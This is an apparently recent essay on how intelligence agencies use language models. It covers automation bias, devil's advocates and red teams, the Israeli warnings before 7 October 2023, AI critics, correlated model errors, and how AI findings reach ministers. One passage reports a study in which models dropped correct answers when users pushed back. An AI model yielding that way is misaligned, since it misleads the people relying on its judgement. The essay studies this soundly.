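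For the port, one analyst might give an attack 60%, an exercise 50% and a bluff 20%, which adds up to 130%. The simplest correction is to divide each figure by 1.3, giving about 46%, 38% and 15%. A manager could then average these with the corrected figures of four colleagues. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between people. If all five have read the same AI draft, they may all overestimate the chance of an attack, and averaging won't correct that. They therefore need to write down their figures before they open the draft.

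Other tests of ACH give it little more support. Whitesmith found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. Many studies of these biases have used fewer than 50 people, and she points out that a small sample does not necessarily make a test weak. Her experiment built on one first described in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004). According to Dhami and colleagues' summary of the published version, ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no analytic experience but not among experienced analysts, who had shown less of it from the start. That study had only 24 participants.

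In his chapter, Heuer calls ACH a "proven process", which these results do not support. He also argues, more modestly, that its thoroughness suits controversial issues where analysts want an audit trail of what they considered. That benefit does not depend on ACH producing better answers.

Supporters can also object that only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as the method requires, so the training may have failed rather than the technique. This would reassure an agency only if it planned to train people much better. A more serious objection is that the instructions named all four tribes, so the task could not show whether ACH helps analysts think of explanations that nobody has mentioned. An analyst who receives a short list of hypotheses from a language model needs that help.

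On this evidence, it seems reasonable to use a matrix to find out which items matter and to leave a record for reviewers. Analysts should add base rates and not rely on the totals alone to choose an answer. The case for making ACH compulsory is weak.

### Changing the order of work

Designers have tried to reduce over-reliance on a machine's advice by changing when and how people see it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people, who chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's choice, while others had to wait for the advice or click to request it.

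These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice with an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An agency that chooses its software by asking analysts what they like could easily reject the design that reduces over-reliance most. The designs also helped more, on average, when participants were people who enjoy demanding thought.

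**Recording a judgement first** is the easiest of these ideas to apply to an assessment. Before opening the model's draft, the analyst spends ten minutes writing down her probabilities, her main reason and what would change her mind. A 2025 experiment suggests that she should not expect this to make her much more accurate. Selin Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases and an AI system that compared its opinion with theirs. The clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their opinion before the AI and 85% when the AI gave its opinion first. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Because the AI alone scored 90%, the experiment is a better test of how people use good advice than of whether they catch bad advice.

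For intelligence work, the stronger argument is that the record lets the manager question a change in the analyst's judgement. Suppose the analyst wrote "attack 40%" at 10:05, and her afternoon draft says an attack is "likely", which means at least 55%. The manager can ask what changed. If she raised her estimate because the model's output included the blood delivery, which she had missed, the model helped. If she can say only that the model's account was persuasive, her new judgement doesn't have enough support.

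The agency can also score these records later, when it knows whether the army attacked. Payment and feedback helped people reject wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, so scoring could be worthwhile, though analysts would wait months for feedback and get it on fewer questions. The main risk is that an analyst defends her first estimate out of pride and ignores a model that is right. Managers can reduce that risk by treating a well-explained revision as good work.

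**Requiring a reason for agreement** reverses a common arrangement, in which a user can accept a machine's output with one click but has to explain a rejection. Agreeing is therefore easier for anyone in a hurry. Under this requirement, the analyst would have to name the evidence that led her to accept the model's main judgement and say why that evidence fits an exercise less well. The finding that accountability for accuracy reduced commission errors gives this some indirect support. But people learn to fill in required boxes without much thought. After a month, the reasons may all read "consistent with reporting", or the analyst may ask the model to write them. The requirement is probably worth having only for key judgements, and only if a manager reads the reasons.

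**Showing evidence without a conclusion** leaves the analyst to draw one. The model could group the week's calls by subject, mark contradictions and give the references, without estimating how likely an attack is. In 2022 Gajos and Lena Mamykina reported three experiments on a similar idea, again with choices about nutrition. People who received an AI recommendation with an explanation made better decisions but learned nothing they could use later, whether they saw the recommendation immediately or only after making their own choice. People who received only the explanation, and had to reach their own conclusion, made better decisions and also learned.

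This arrangement does not protect the analyst from omissions, because the model still selects the evidence. It also takes longer, so an agency might use it for the two or three most important judgements in a paper and let the model draft the background paragraphs in full.

The extra time need not use up all the time AI saves. Suppose a model cuts the time needed to draft a paper from eight hours to two. The analyst could spend two of the six hours saved recording her own view and reading the sources behind the key judgements, and the paper would still reach her manager four hours earlier.

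### Whether analysts will lose the skill to judge

All these remedies depend on the analyst being able to tell a good judgement from a bad one. Today's senior analysts learned to do this by writing hundreds of drafts and having managers reject them. A recruit who mostly edits a model's prose will get less of that practice, and in 15 years she may be the line manager reviewing other analysts' drafts.

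Evidence from medicine suggests that using AI may weaken people's unaided skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help detect growths called adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain some of the fall. It also concerns a visual skill that doctors practise often, and nobody has published a similar measurement for intelligence analysts.

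Agencies could check quite cheaply whether analysts' unaided work is getting worse. They could ask analysts to write one paper in ten without a language model, have reviewers score these papers without knowing who wrote them, and track the scores over several years. Writing these papers would also help analysts keep some of their skill. Starting soon would be wise, because an agency that waits until every analyst uses AI will have no earlier scores for comparison.

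If models continue to improve, some of these skills, possibly including writing clear prose, may stop mattering, as mental arithmetic did for accountants. But as long as a human signs the paper, it seems harder to give up the ability to notice that a question assumes its own answer, or that a source could not have known what he reported.

### The argument inside the CIA in 2026

*Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, has published arguments about the use of AI in intelligence work for several years. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called the drive to put generative AI into the most sensitive systems "irresponsible, at best", because the applications were brittle and untested, and warned that agencies could become too dependent on them. Models have improved enormously since then, which makes brittleness less of a concern but dependence more of one. *Emergent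 Intelligence* (2025) took nearly the opposite view, proposing teams of people and machines that collect, analyse and disseminate intelligence at the same time.

In June 2026 a researcher at the National Intelligence University, which teaches American intelligence staff, argued in the journal that generative AI differs from earlier tools because it takes part in forming a judgement. Satellites and databases changed the material analysts worked with, but a language model also influences how they frame the problem. She called for papers to separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts used. She also wanted agencies to use several models, teach analysts about AI's limits, audit cases where AI contributed to a wrong assessment, and protect dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques. She worried that junior analysts would have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that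 teach them to think.

Marking AI contributions would give line managers information that many of them now lack. A note beside each key judgement would be more useful than a label on the whole paper, because once models contribute to nearly every draft, "produced with AI assistance" won't help anyone decide where to look. A note might read, "The model proposed this explanation. The analyst had recorded an exercise as more likely." Her support for structured techniques and training needs more caution, given the results for ACH and the finding that training does not prevent automation bias, but protecting dissent doesn't depend on either.

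Two articles followed in September. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, who writes under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as a delegation. Decision makers cannot attend a foreign government's meetings or inspect its missiles, so they entrust their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. On that description, an analyst who has a model write the first draft is delegating work already delegated to her. The Foreign Secretary relied on her expertise and may not know that the analyst has passed on part of the task. It would be reasonable to expect the analyst to know the subject well enough to notice when the model is wrong, and to be able to defend every key judgement without referring to the model.

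Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, is more worried about delay. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, he argues that technology is increasing the pressure for radical change to meet customers' demands, and he proposes investments and policy changes to bring it about. He warns that without change, the intelligence community could be obsolete before it knows it. This is plausible, because a minister whose own AI assistant can answer a question about the port in a minute may not wait two days for an assessment, and she will then get no analytic review at all. That is a good reason to shorten the parts of the process that add little, but a weaker reason to shorten the questioning of key judgements, which is much of what an agency can offer that a chatbot cannot.

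The CIA's leaders hold a view closer to Schlickenmaier's. CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, said the agency would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", because no approach is risk-free. He said that buying a major piece of technology used to take as long as 24 months on average, followed by at least nine months of security assessment. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months. He also said that "only people can decide which path to follow".

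An agency can correct course only if it finds out that something has gone wrong. A cyber tool may fail visibly, but a model that makes analysts slightly too confident about attacks could go unnoticed for years unless the agency keeps their earlier judgements and scores them. Ratcliffe did not describe any such scoring or say who must approve a paper that a model has written.

Ellis said in April 2026 that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called it fully autonomous. Defense One's account is more cautious and does not mention whether anyone edited or approved the report. The public accounts establish at most that the report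 was written without humans, not that it was sent to a policymaker without a human check.

The agency has given general assurances about future products. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that humans would still be "looped into the process", and Ellis said they would continue to make the important decisions. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, asserts that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

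Requiring a human to sign every paper would not ensure proper checking, because an officer can sign after two hours of checking or after four seconds. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. If an officer had ten agents that each produced one draft a day, she would have 45 minutes for each draft in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, if she did nothing else. If a proper check takes two hours, she could complete only three before signing, and the other seven drafts would have to wait or be signed without one.

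## Independent challengers: devil's advocates, red teams and AI critics

An officer who has ten drafts to sign will mostly check whether each one is good enough to send. Someone who gains nothing from sending them is better placed to check whether all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption.

### What a challenger needs

A line manager reviews the port assessment because it is her team's product, and she has good reasons to want it finished. An independent challenger works outside the production line. He may be a devil's advocate, who need not believe what he argues, or part of a red team, which takes the adversary's side and asks what the general would do. In either role he needs four things:

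- **A mandate** to question any judgement, including those that nobody has asked him about. Without one, he will see only the drafts that analysts choose to show him.
- **Access** to the raw material. If he reads only the draft, he can criticise its reasoning but has no way to notice that the driver's call about going home on Friday is missing.
- **The right to publish** his own paper without the analysts' consent. Otherwise his objection may shrink to half a sentence during coordination.
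- **A route to the top**, so that the official whose judgement he disputes can't stop the paper from reaching the Foreign Secretary.

The more independent a challenger is, the harder it may be for him to keep his access. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review by the Israeli think tank INSS of a 2023 book on the best-known unit of this kind, explains that a challenger's job is to unsettle people, which damages his relations with the analysts. They may stop including him in the discussions where they form their judgements, and his criticism then gets worse because he no longer knows the details. The book's partial remedy is more dialogue with analysts.

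Dialogue also has a drawback, because a challenger who depends on analysts' goodwill may soften his criticism to keep it. An agency could reduce this problem by giving him a right of access through the computer system, so that he can open the calls about the convoy whether or not the port team likes him.

### Israel's review department

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with a joint attack. Israeli military intelligence (Aman) had believed that Egypt would not fight until it had a stronger air force and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, found that Aman had ample evidence of the coming attack but explained it away. On the commission's recommendation, Aman set up a review department, which serves as a challenge function. Israelis often call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for "the opposite is more likely". In *פרקליט השטן* ("The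 Devil's Advocate"), Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023) complain that the Hebrew word for "review" sounds mechanical and shares a root with "criticism", which puts people off.

On paper, the department had most of what a challenger needs. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes experienced officers who sent memos directly to the head of Aman and to all major decision makers. They also wrote papers on drastic changes that the defence establishment thought unlikely.

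Aman is Israel's main producer of national assessments, and the country has no committee like the JIC to combine the agencies' views, according to the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel*. The department therefore depended on the head of the organisation it was criticising, which weakened its position. The book found that the department was most effective when the head of Aman trusted its chief. It also argued that the department was falling behind, because Aman was producing far more material than a small staff could read, the reviewers lacked technical skills, and analysts increasingly trusted numbers and automation.

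By 2023 the department consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre.

### The warnings before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, which governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed 1,221 people, by the AFP news agency's count. Israel's military campaign in Gaza had killed at least 69,179 Palestinians by November 2025, according to Gaza's health ministry (Space War carried both figures).

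Hanauer and Connell collected the warnings that Israel had received, which came from several kinds of source.

| When | Who warned | What they reported | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | The intelligence officer of the army's Gaza Division | Hamas had a plan for a mass invasion, which Israel called Jericho Wall | Senior officials thought Hamas could not carry it out |
| July 2023 | "V", a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications | Elite Hamas battalions were practising attacks on Israeli communities twice a week | A senior officer called the scenario imaginary |
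| Before late September 2023 | An agent of Shin Bet, the domestic security service | Hamas would attack in the week after Yom Kippur | Managers expected more reports if the threat was real |
| The weeks before the attack | Soldiers watching the border | Fighters were drilling and studying the fence almost daily | Superiors dismissed the reports |
| 21 to 27 September 2023 | The head of the review department | Hamas would soon start a confrontation | No known change |
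| The night of 6 October | Signals intelligence | Dozens of Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards | Commanders thought it was probably an exercise |

The review department's chief warned four times in September, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent out papers on the 21st and 26th, spoke at Aman's annual strategic assessment session on the 26th, and repeated his argument in front of the head of Aman on the 27th. He argued that Hamas wanted to disrupt Israel's growing ties with Saudi Arabia and was worried about the recovery of its rival, the Palestinian Authority.

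He later wrote, in an account reported by Israel's Channel 12, that his papers had gone to all the decision makers in the army and the government. His account does not show that ministers read them, but the head of Aman did hear the argument in person.

His warning was right about Hamas's intentions but less specific than it can seem in hindsight. He gave no date, and the title of an Israeli news report that Hanauer and Connell cite suggests that he had imagined terrorist attacks and attempted kidnappings. In the published extracts, he argues from regional politics and does not mention Jericho Wall or the drills. V, by contrast, could describe the training in detail but had to persuade the Gaza Division's intelligence staff, who already thought that Hamas wanted calm. A paper combining his reasons for an attack with her evidence of preparations would have been much harder to dismiss, but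 nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone wrote one.

### Why the assessment did not change

Most senior Israeli officials believed that Hamas preferred governing Gaza to fighting and was too weak to invade. Hanauer and Connell describe how these officials interpreted each new report to fit that belief, treating an invasion plan as an aspiration and the drills as a show. In September 2023 the Gaza Division's intelligence officer reported that six Hamas battalions were training weekly, but stressed how much Hamas gained from a quiet border.

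The historian Uri Bar-Joseph told Milshtein (2026, *50 years and one day*) that in 1973 many people inside Aman saw the danger and its head ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. A challenger's job is much harder when most of the directorate is wrong, because he finds few allies among the analysts and his readers hear the same reassurance from everyone else.

The department's role may also have made its warnings easier to discount. If a unit's job is to argue the opposite, a busy general can dismiss its latest paper as routine. Aman had also warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in March and July that year that Iran and its allies, including Hamas, might exploit Israel's political crisis, according to The New Arab's *Israel PM Benjamin Netanyahu 'twice ignored intel warnings of attack on Israel'*. Without a record of how often the department had been wrong, it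 is hard to say how much attention its September papers deserved.

Sternberg and his colleagues would judge the department by whether it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, not by that record. This is reasonable, because if a devil's advocate were usually right, it should be doing the main analysis instead. But by their standard, the department could fail only if it stopped raising objections. A better measure would be how often its papers lead someone to collect more intelligence or take a precaution.

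In September 2023, such a request could have been as modest as restoring Unit 8200's night and weekend coverage of Gaza for a month. The unit had stopped that coverage, and the attack came early on a Saturday. Generals who rejected the department's thesis might still have agreed to the request.

A few hours before the attack, Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, asked Aman to question the assumption that Hamas did not want war. This was the first known request from a senior commander for a sceptical look at the intelligence on Gaza. Hamas had activated Israeli SIM cards in earlier exercises, so it was understandable to treat the activations that night as another false alarm. But in *October 7*, Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026) report five unusual signs that night, including movements by rocket and anti-tank units and the Hamas military chief's entry into an emergency shelter. A challenger could have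 asked how often all five had occurred together.

### Did reliance on technology contribute?

Hanauer and Connell blame over-reliance on technical collection and border technology, among other causes. The evidence is strongest for the border technology. Israel had spent $1.5 billion on a barrier with sensors and remote-controlled guns, but Hamas quickly cut their power or destroyed them. Israel had few human sources left in Gaza, and its army had closed the unit that monitored Arabic social media.

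Yet technical collection also produced some of the best warnings. V worked from intercepts, and the border soldiers watched through cameras. Unit 8200 had even stopped collecting some signals, including Hamas's walkie-talkie traffic, because it thought the effort was wasted. More human sources might have helped, but Shin Bet's managers disregarded the one who warned them.

The army's own review supports this. A panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman examined 25 internal inquiries and interviewed 80 officials, according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. The panel concluded that Israel already had direct intelligence that should have led to an alert. The six causes that Israel National News lists from the panel's report include a mistaken view of Hamas, a failure to deal with Jericho Wall and a flawed organisational culture, but not technology.

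A later finding is closer to automation bias. The Turgeman panel noticed that nobody had investigated the handling of Jericho Wall, so the army appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to do it (The Times of Israel, *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack*). In July 2026 Numa said he was shocked that serious people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners (Israel National News). A transcript can lose a speaker's tone, and a reader who doesn't know the culture may miss what a phrase implies. But Numa did not give an example of a warning that was lost because of the software.

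On the public evidence, faith in technology left the border badly defended and may have left Aman with fewer people who could interpret what they heard. That faith does not explain why officers rejected warnings that people had already interpreted correctly. These conclusions are provisional because the army has mostly investigated itself, and Israel still had no state commission of inquiry by October 2026, according to *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026).

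### American attempts to build a challenger

The 1973 war surprised the CIA as well. Its director, William Colby, told Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, that analysis needed "an automatic challenge" to the consensus. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, tells how the idea failed. Colby's staff spent most of 1974 on a proposal and interviewed senior managers, who raised several objections:

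- Analysts and their managers could deal with dissent better while they were still writing the paper.
- A devil's advocate tends to take ever more extreme positions, because everyone knows he is playing a role.
- Policymakers would not know what to do with a second opinion that the agencies themselves did not believe.

The staff noticed that managers most readily accepted the versions least likely to have any effect. Some managers conceded that a formal challenge made sense where being wrong would seriously harm the United States. That would be a good rule for choosing which papers to challenge, and it would have applied to Gaza, where the army thought an invasion unlikely but knew how much harm one could do.

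Within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, created the Red Cell, the agency's first lasting red team. This small group wrote short, speculative papers meant to make senior officials uncomfortable. In 2010, WikiLeaks published one about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

Unlike the Israeli department, the Red Cell mostly explored possibilities that other analysts had not considered, and did not have to attack a colleague's draft. This probably made it easier to accept, and its founder was also its most important reader. But a minister can enjoy a speculative paper without changing his view of the port, because the paper does not identify which judgement he should revise.

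Congress then made alternative analysis a legal duty. Section 1017 of the 2004 intelligence reform act required the new Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out "red-team analysis" of their conclusions "as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" lets agencies decide when they need a challenge. A red team should test for misplaced confidence, but an agency that is confident in its judgement will see less need for one.

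### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that people made better decisions when they received an expert's plan with a devil's advocate's criticism of it than when they received only the plan. He found no clear advantage for dialectical inquiry, in which someone also argues for a complete counter-plan. This partly answers the American managers of 1974, since a challenger may help by exposing weak assumptions even without a better forecast.

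In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with an assigned devil's advocate. This held for three versions of the advocate's role, including one in which the group knew that the advocate believed what she was arguing. Nemeth's explanation is that people respond to the courage and conviction of someone who disagrees without being told to.

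Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar in 2002 with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed searched for information in a less one-sided way than like-minded groups that used a devil's advocate.

These were short experiments with no secret evidence, and nobody risked a career by disagreeing. Nemeth measured ideas and solutions, which provide little evidence of whether a group would predict an attack correctly. The results still suggest that an agency should look for real disagreement before assigning someone to disagree. If analysts write down their probabilities before reading a model's draft, the manager may find that one of them put the probability of an exercise at 70%. That analyst should write the dissent under her own name. An assigned challenger is most useful when everyone agrees, because then there is no sincere dissenter.

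The Israeli case fits neither category neatly. The head of the review department seems to have believed his warning, but his readers may have taken it for role-play because of his job title.

### Setting a language model to attack a draft

A language model can now do some of this work on every paper. For the port assessment, an agency might use one in five steps:

1. Start a new session, preferably with a model from a different developer, so that the critic has not seen the conversation that produced the draft.
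2. Give it the original calls, the agent's report and the test results for the truck counter as well as the draft.
3. Ask it for particular things, such as the strongest case for an exercise, the sentences that their sources do not support, and the evidence that would settle the matter.
4. Save its objections before the analyst replies, so that later discussion can't soften them.
5. Have the analyst answer the objections that could change a key judgement, and send both to her manager.

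The same method works on another model's output. Two models can also argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged disputed factual claims about COVID-19 roughly 10% more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing from one. The gain was 15% for people with mainstream views and about 5% for sceptics. The single adviser could be arguing for the false side, so the experiment supports hearing both sides more than it supports using AI. The result also may not apply to intelligence analysis, where the best evidence on a general's plans may be one phone call, because public evidence on COVID-19 is plentiful.

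In a smaller 2025 study, Ian Drosos and colleagues added brief criticisms to an AI's suggestions while 24 people drew up shortlists. The criticisms prompted some participants to think more critically, but a study of that size and kind can't establish whether their shortlists improved. In OpenAI's 2024 work on a model that criticises computer code, teams of people and the model found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, which is a reason to keep a person involved.

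The case for an AI critic is mostly practical. It is inexpensive, can review every draft at any hour, and has no career to risk by disagreeing. Israel's review department had only a handful of people to cover every threat the country faced. A model could at least have compared the Jericho Wall plan with each week's reports of drills.

A commander can ignore an AI critic even more easily than a human one. The AI has no career to lose, which gives it some protection from pressure, but a manager who dislikes its objections can change its instructions in a minute, without anyone having to resign or be dismissed. The agency should therefore keep a record of those instructions and let someone outside the team inspect them.

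Models may also change their answers when a user pushes back. Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged three models on their answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. Newer models may do better, but an agency can easily test its own by having analysts reject the models' valid objections with confident replies that contain no argument.

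People can also come to trust the AI critic too much. If it finds no serious problem, the analyst may take that as approval and the manager may skip her own check. A partial remedy is to plant known errors in some drafts and show users how many the critic caught, such as "found 14 of 20 planted errors this month".

### When models share the same mistake

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

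At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so in about nine out of ten cases where the majority failed, some model had the correct answer. Israel was in a similar position in 2023, when its leaders had received correct warnings but could not, or would not, tell them apart from the rest. This makes it more useful for an agency to have a person review the questions on which models disagree than to take the majority answer. With 15 models, there would probably be too many disagreements to review, so the agency would have to limit reviews to key judgements.

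Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. At that level, averaging the three reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 32% at a correlation of 0.2. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research and may not be a fair comparison. Some shared error is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

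Buying models from several developers should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same basic design, share more errors. It also found that accurate models share more errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. Giving the critic different evidence may help more than using a different model. For example, the critic could work from the recordings while the drafting model works from the translations.

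### Protecting people who disagree

V told her superiors that Hamas was preparing for war, and a senior commander threatened one of the border soldiers with a court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". Three years later, in September 2026, the army dismissed the Gaza Division intelligence officer who had allegedly called detailed warnings imaginary (Swan (2026), in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*). In October its chief of staff honoured V (Kempinski (2026), in *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7*). Recognition this late may not reassure anyone with a warning to give today. The October Council, a group of bereaved families and survivors, cites soldiers and officials who say that people still fear raising warnings (Gordon and Rubinstein (2026), in *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*). A campaigning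 group collected these testimonies, so they cannot show how common the fear is.

In the United States, both sides of a dispute over politicisation say they are defending honest analysis. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the American intelligence agencies, concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. President Trump had relied on the claim that it was to deport Venezuelans under a wartime law. In May Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. In August she revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials.

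Critics see the dismissals and revocations as punishment for unwelcome conclusions. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that these actions are teaching intelligence staff that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent.

The administration says it is removing people who themselves politicised intelligence. Its best evidence concerns the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. A CIA review that Ratcliffe released in July 2025 found that the agency's leaders had rushed the work and included material from the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump, over the objections of senior CIA specialists on Russia. The review did not overturn the finding that Russia had interfered. If the review's account is right, leaders overrode legitimate dissent in that case too.

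Both complaints can be true. Evidence that earlier leaders overrode specialists does not show that the officials Gabbard dismissed had done anything wrong. But a director must be able to remove an analyst who distorts evidence, and that would be impossible if critics treated every dismissal as reprisal. Motive is hard to prove from outside. Whatever the motive, other analysts saw two senior officials lose their jobs weeks after an assessment that embarrassed the president, and they may write the next one more cautiously.

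American law gives limited protection to analysts who dissent. It protects intelligence staff who report lawbreaking, mismanagement or abuse of authority through approved channels, but simply disagreeing with an assessment, such as by writing that an attack is unlikely, doesn't count as reporting any of these. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, courts have also been very reluctant to question the merits of a decision to revoke a clearance, and an analyst can't do her job without one. The ODNI ombuds can make recommendations about complaints of political pressure.

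An agency could better protect its challengers by appointing them for a fixed period, letting someone outside the units they criticise choose their next post, and requiring an independent panel to find poor tradecraft before anyone removes them for it. The panel would protect a director who has good grounds for removing a challenger as well as an analyst who has done nothing wrong.

None of this would have been enough in Israel in September 2023. No public account suggests that anyone punished the head of the review department. He wrote what he believed, sent it to senior leaders and presented it to the head of Aman, who did not have to answer him. A rule requiring a written reply within a week, stating what evidence would change the recipient's mind, would have forced someone to list the signs that would precede a Hamas attack. The drills that V had reported in July might well have been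 on that list.

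## Decision makers: what they are told about AI and how they question it

The Foreign Secretary can question the port assessment with more authority than anyone who worked on it. He can delay the meeting, send for the analyst or refuse to act. But he depends on a paper of two or three pages, and its writers have chosen which details he needs. If they don't mention that a program supplied an important fact, he has no reason to ask about the program.

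### How a voice match becomes the word "likely"

Suppose GCHQ has a program that recognises voices. It compares callers near the border with an old recording of the general who commands the landing brigade, the unit that would lead an attack on the port. In one week it checks 10,000 calls and finds one match, on a noisy line. The engineers know how well it works:

| | Clear lines | Noisy lines |
|---|---|---|
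| Calls checked that week | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Other people's calls wrongly matched to the general | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The general's own calls correctly matched | 95% | 60% |

The program averages one false match a week on the 1,000 noisy calls. If the general is hundreds of miles away, the chance of exactly one match on the noisy lines is about 37%. If he is at the border and makes one noisy call, the program can produce exactly one match by recognising him and making no false matches, or by missing him and matching one other caller. The combined chance is also about 37%, so the single match is no evidence that he is at the border.

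Hughes and colleagues set out how technical detail like this should shrink on its way to a minister. The analyst starts with several measures of a model's errors and information about its training data. These become two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency. She combines the two into one "statistical confidence" rating, which then influences her choice of words from the Probability Yardstick and her explanation of analytical confidence. The voice match might go through these steps as follows:

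| Reader | What the reader receives | What the reader can no longer ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | All the error rates and the recording | Nothing yet |
| Analyst | "Accuracy 99.99%, unchanged for a year" | How often the program is wrong on noisy lines |
| Line manager | "Statistical confidence: high" | Whether the rating reflects accuracy, consistency or both |
| Foreign Secretary | "The landing brigade's commander is at the border. An attack is likely. Analytical confidence is moderate." | Whether a program identified the commander |

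The accuracy figure is true, since the program makes about one mistake in 10,000 calls. But more than nine in ten of its false matches come from the noisy lines, and a reader can't tell this from the average.

Some simplification is unavoidable, because a minister can't weigh six error rates before a meeting. Ministers don't see the full file on a human agent either. The mistake here was to take an average before anyone had checked whether it applied to this recording. The analyst could instead select the error rates for noisy lines first and then summarize them: "A program matched one poor recording to the commander's voice. We would expect one false match a week at that quality." The Foreign Secretary could then see, without training in statistics, that someone should listen to the recording.

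### The Turing Institute's exercise with senior officials

Hughes and colleagues based their advice partly on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from several departments discussed an invented election security crisis. The officials received assessments supposedly based on a machine-learning classifier that was technically plausible but did not exist.

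The officials scrutinised the AI findings much more than they normally would other intelligence. A few wanted to know how the developers had trained and evaluated the model and how it had performed in the past. All of them were uncomfortable with results nobody could explain and asked for corroboration from sources people could interpret. They were willing to let an AI finding start an investigation, but not to take a high-stakes action on that finding alone.

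They also trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. This seems sensible, since engineers can test a detection much more easily than an explanation.

Technical knowledge varied widely among the officials. Those who had it led the conversation, and others could not take part in some of it. One of the others, who knew very little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." This caution is more worrying than asking for corroboration, because a minister who feels this way may leave the questioning to whoever sounds most expert.

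It is hard to generalise from 16 people in one discussion, especially as the confident ones may have influenced the rest. The officials knew that researchers were watching, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed their behaviour. They may well have been more careful than they would be on a busy working day. No second group received the same findings with a human source named, so the comparison with other intelligence depends on a general sense of what is usual. Because the classifier's results were fictitious, the exercise could not test whether the officials' doubts led to better decisions.

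The research ended in January 2024, when far fewer officials used AI every day than do now. Hughes and colleagues expected decision makers to want less assurance as they became more familiar with AI. If they were right, the caution they recorded may already have weakened. Familiarity would be a poor reason for less caution, because people can get used to a program without learning anything about its errors.

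### What makes American officers trust military AI

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a military AI technology and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, such as the technology's precision and the number of civilian deaths. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

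| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
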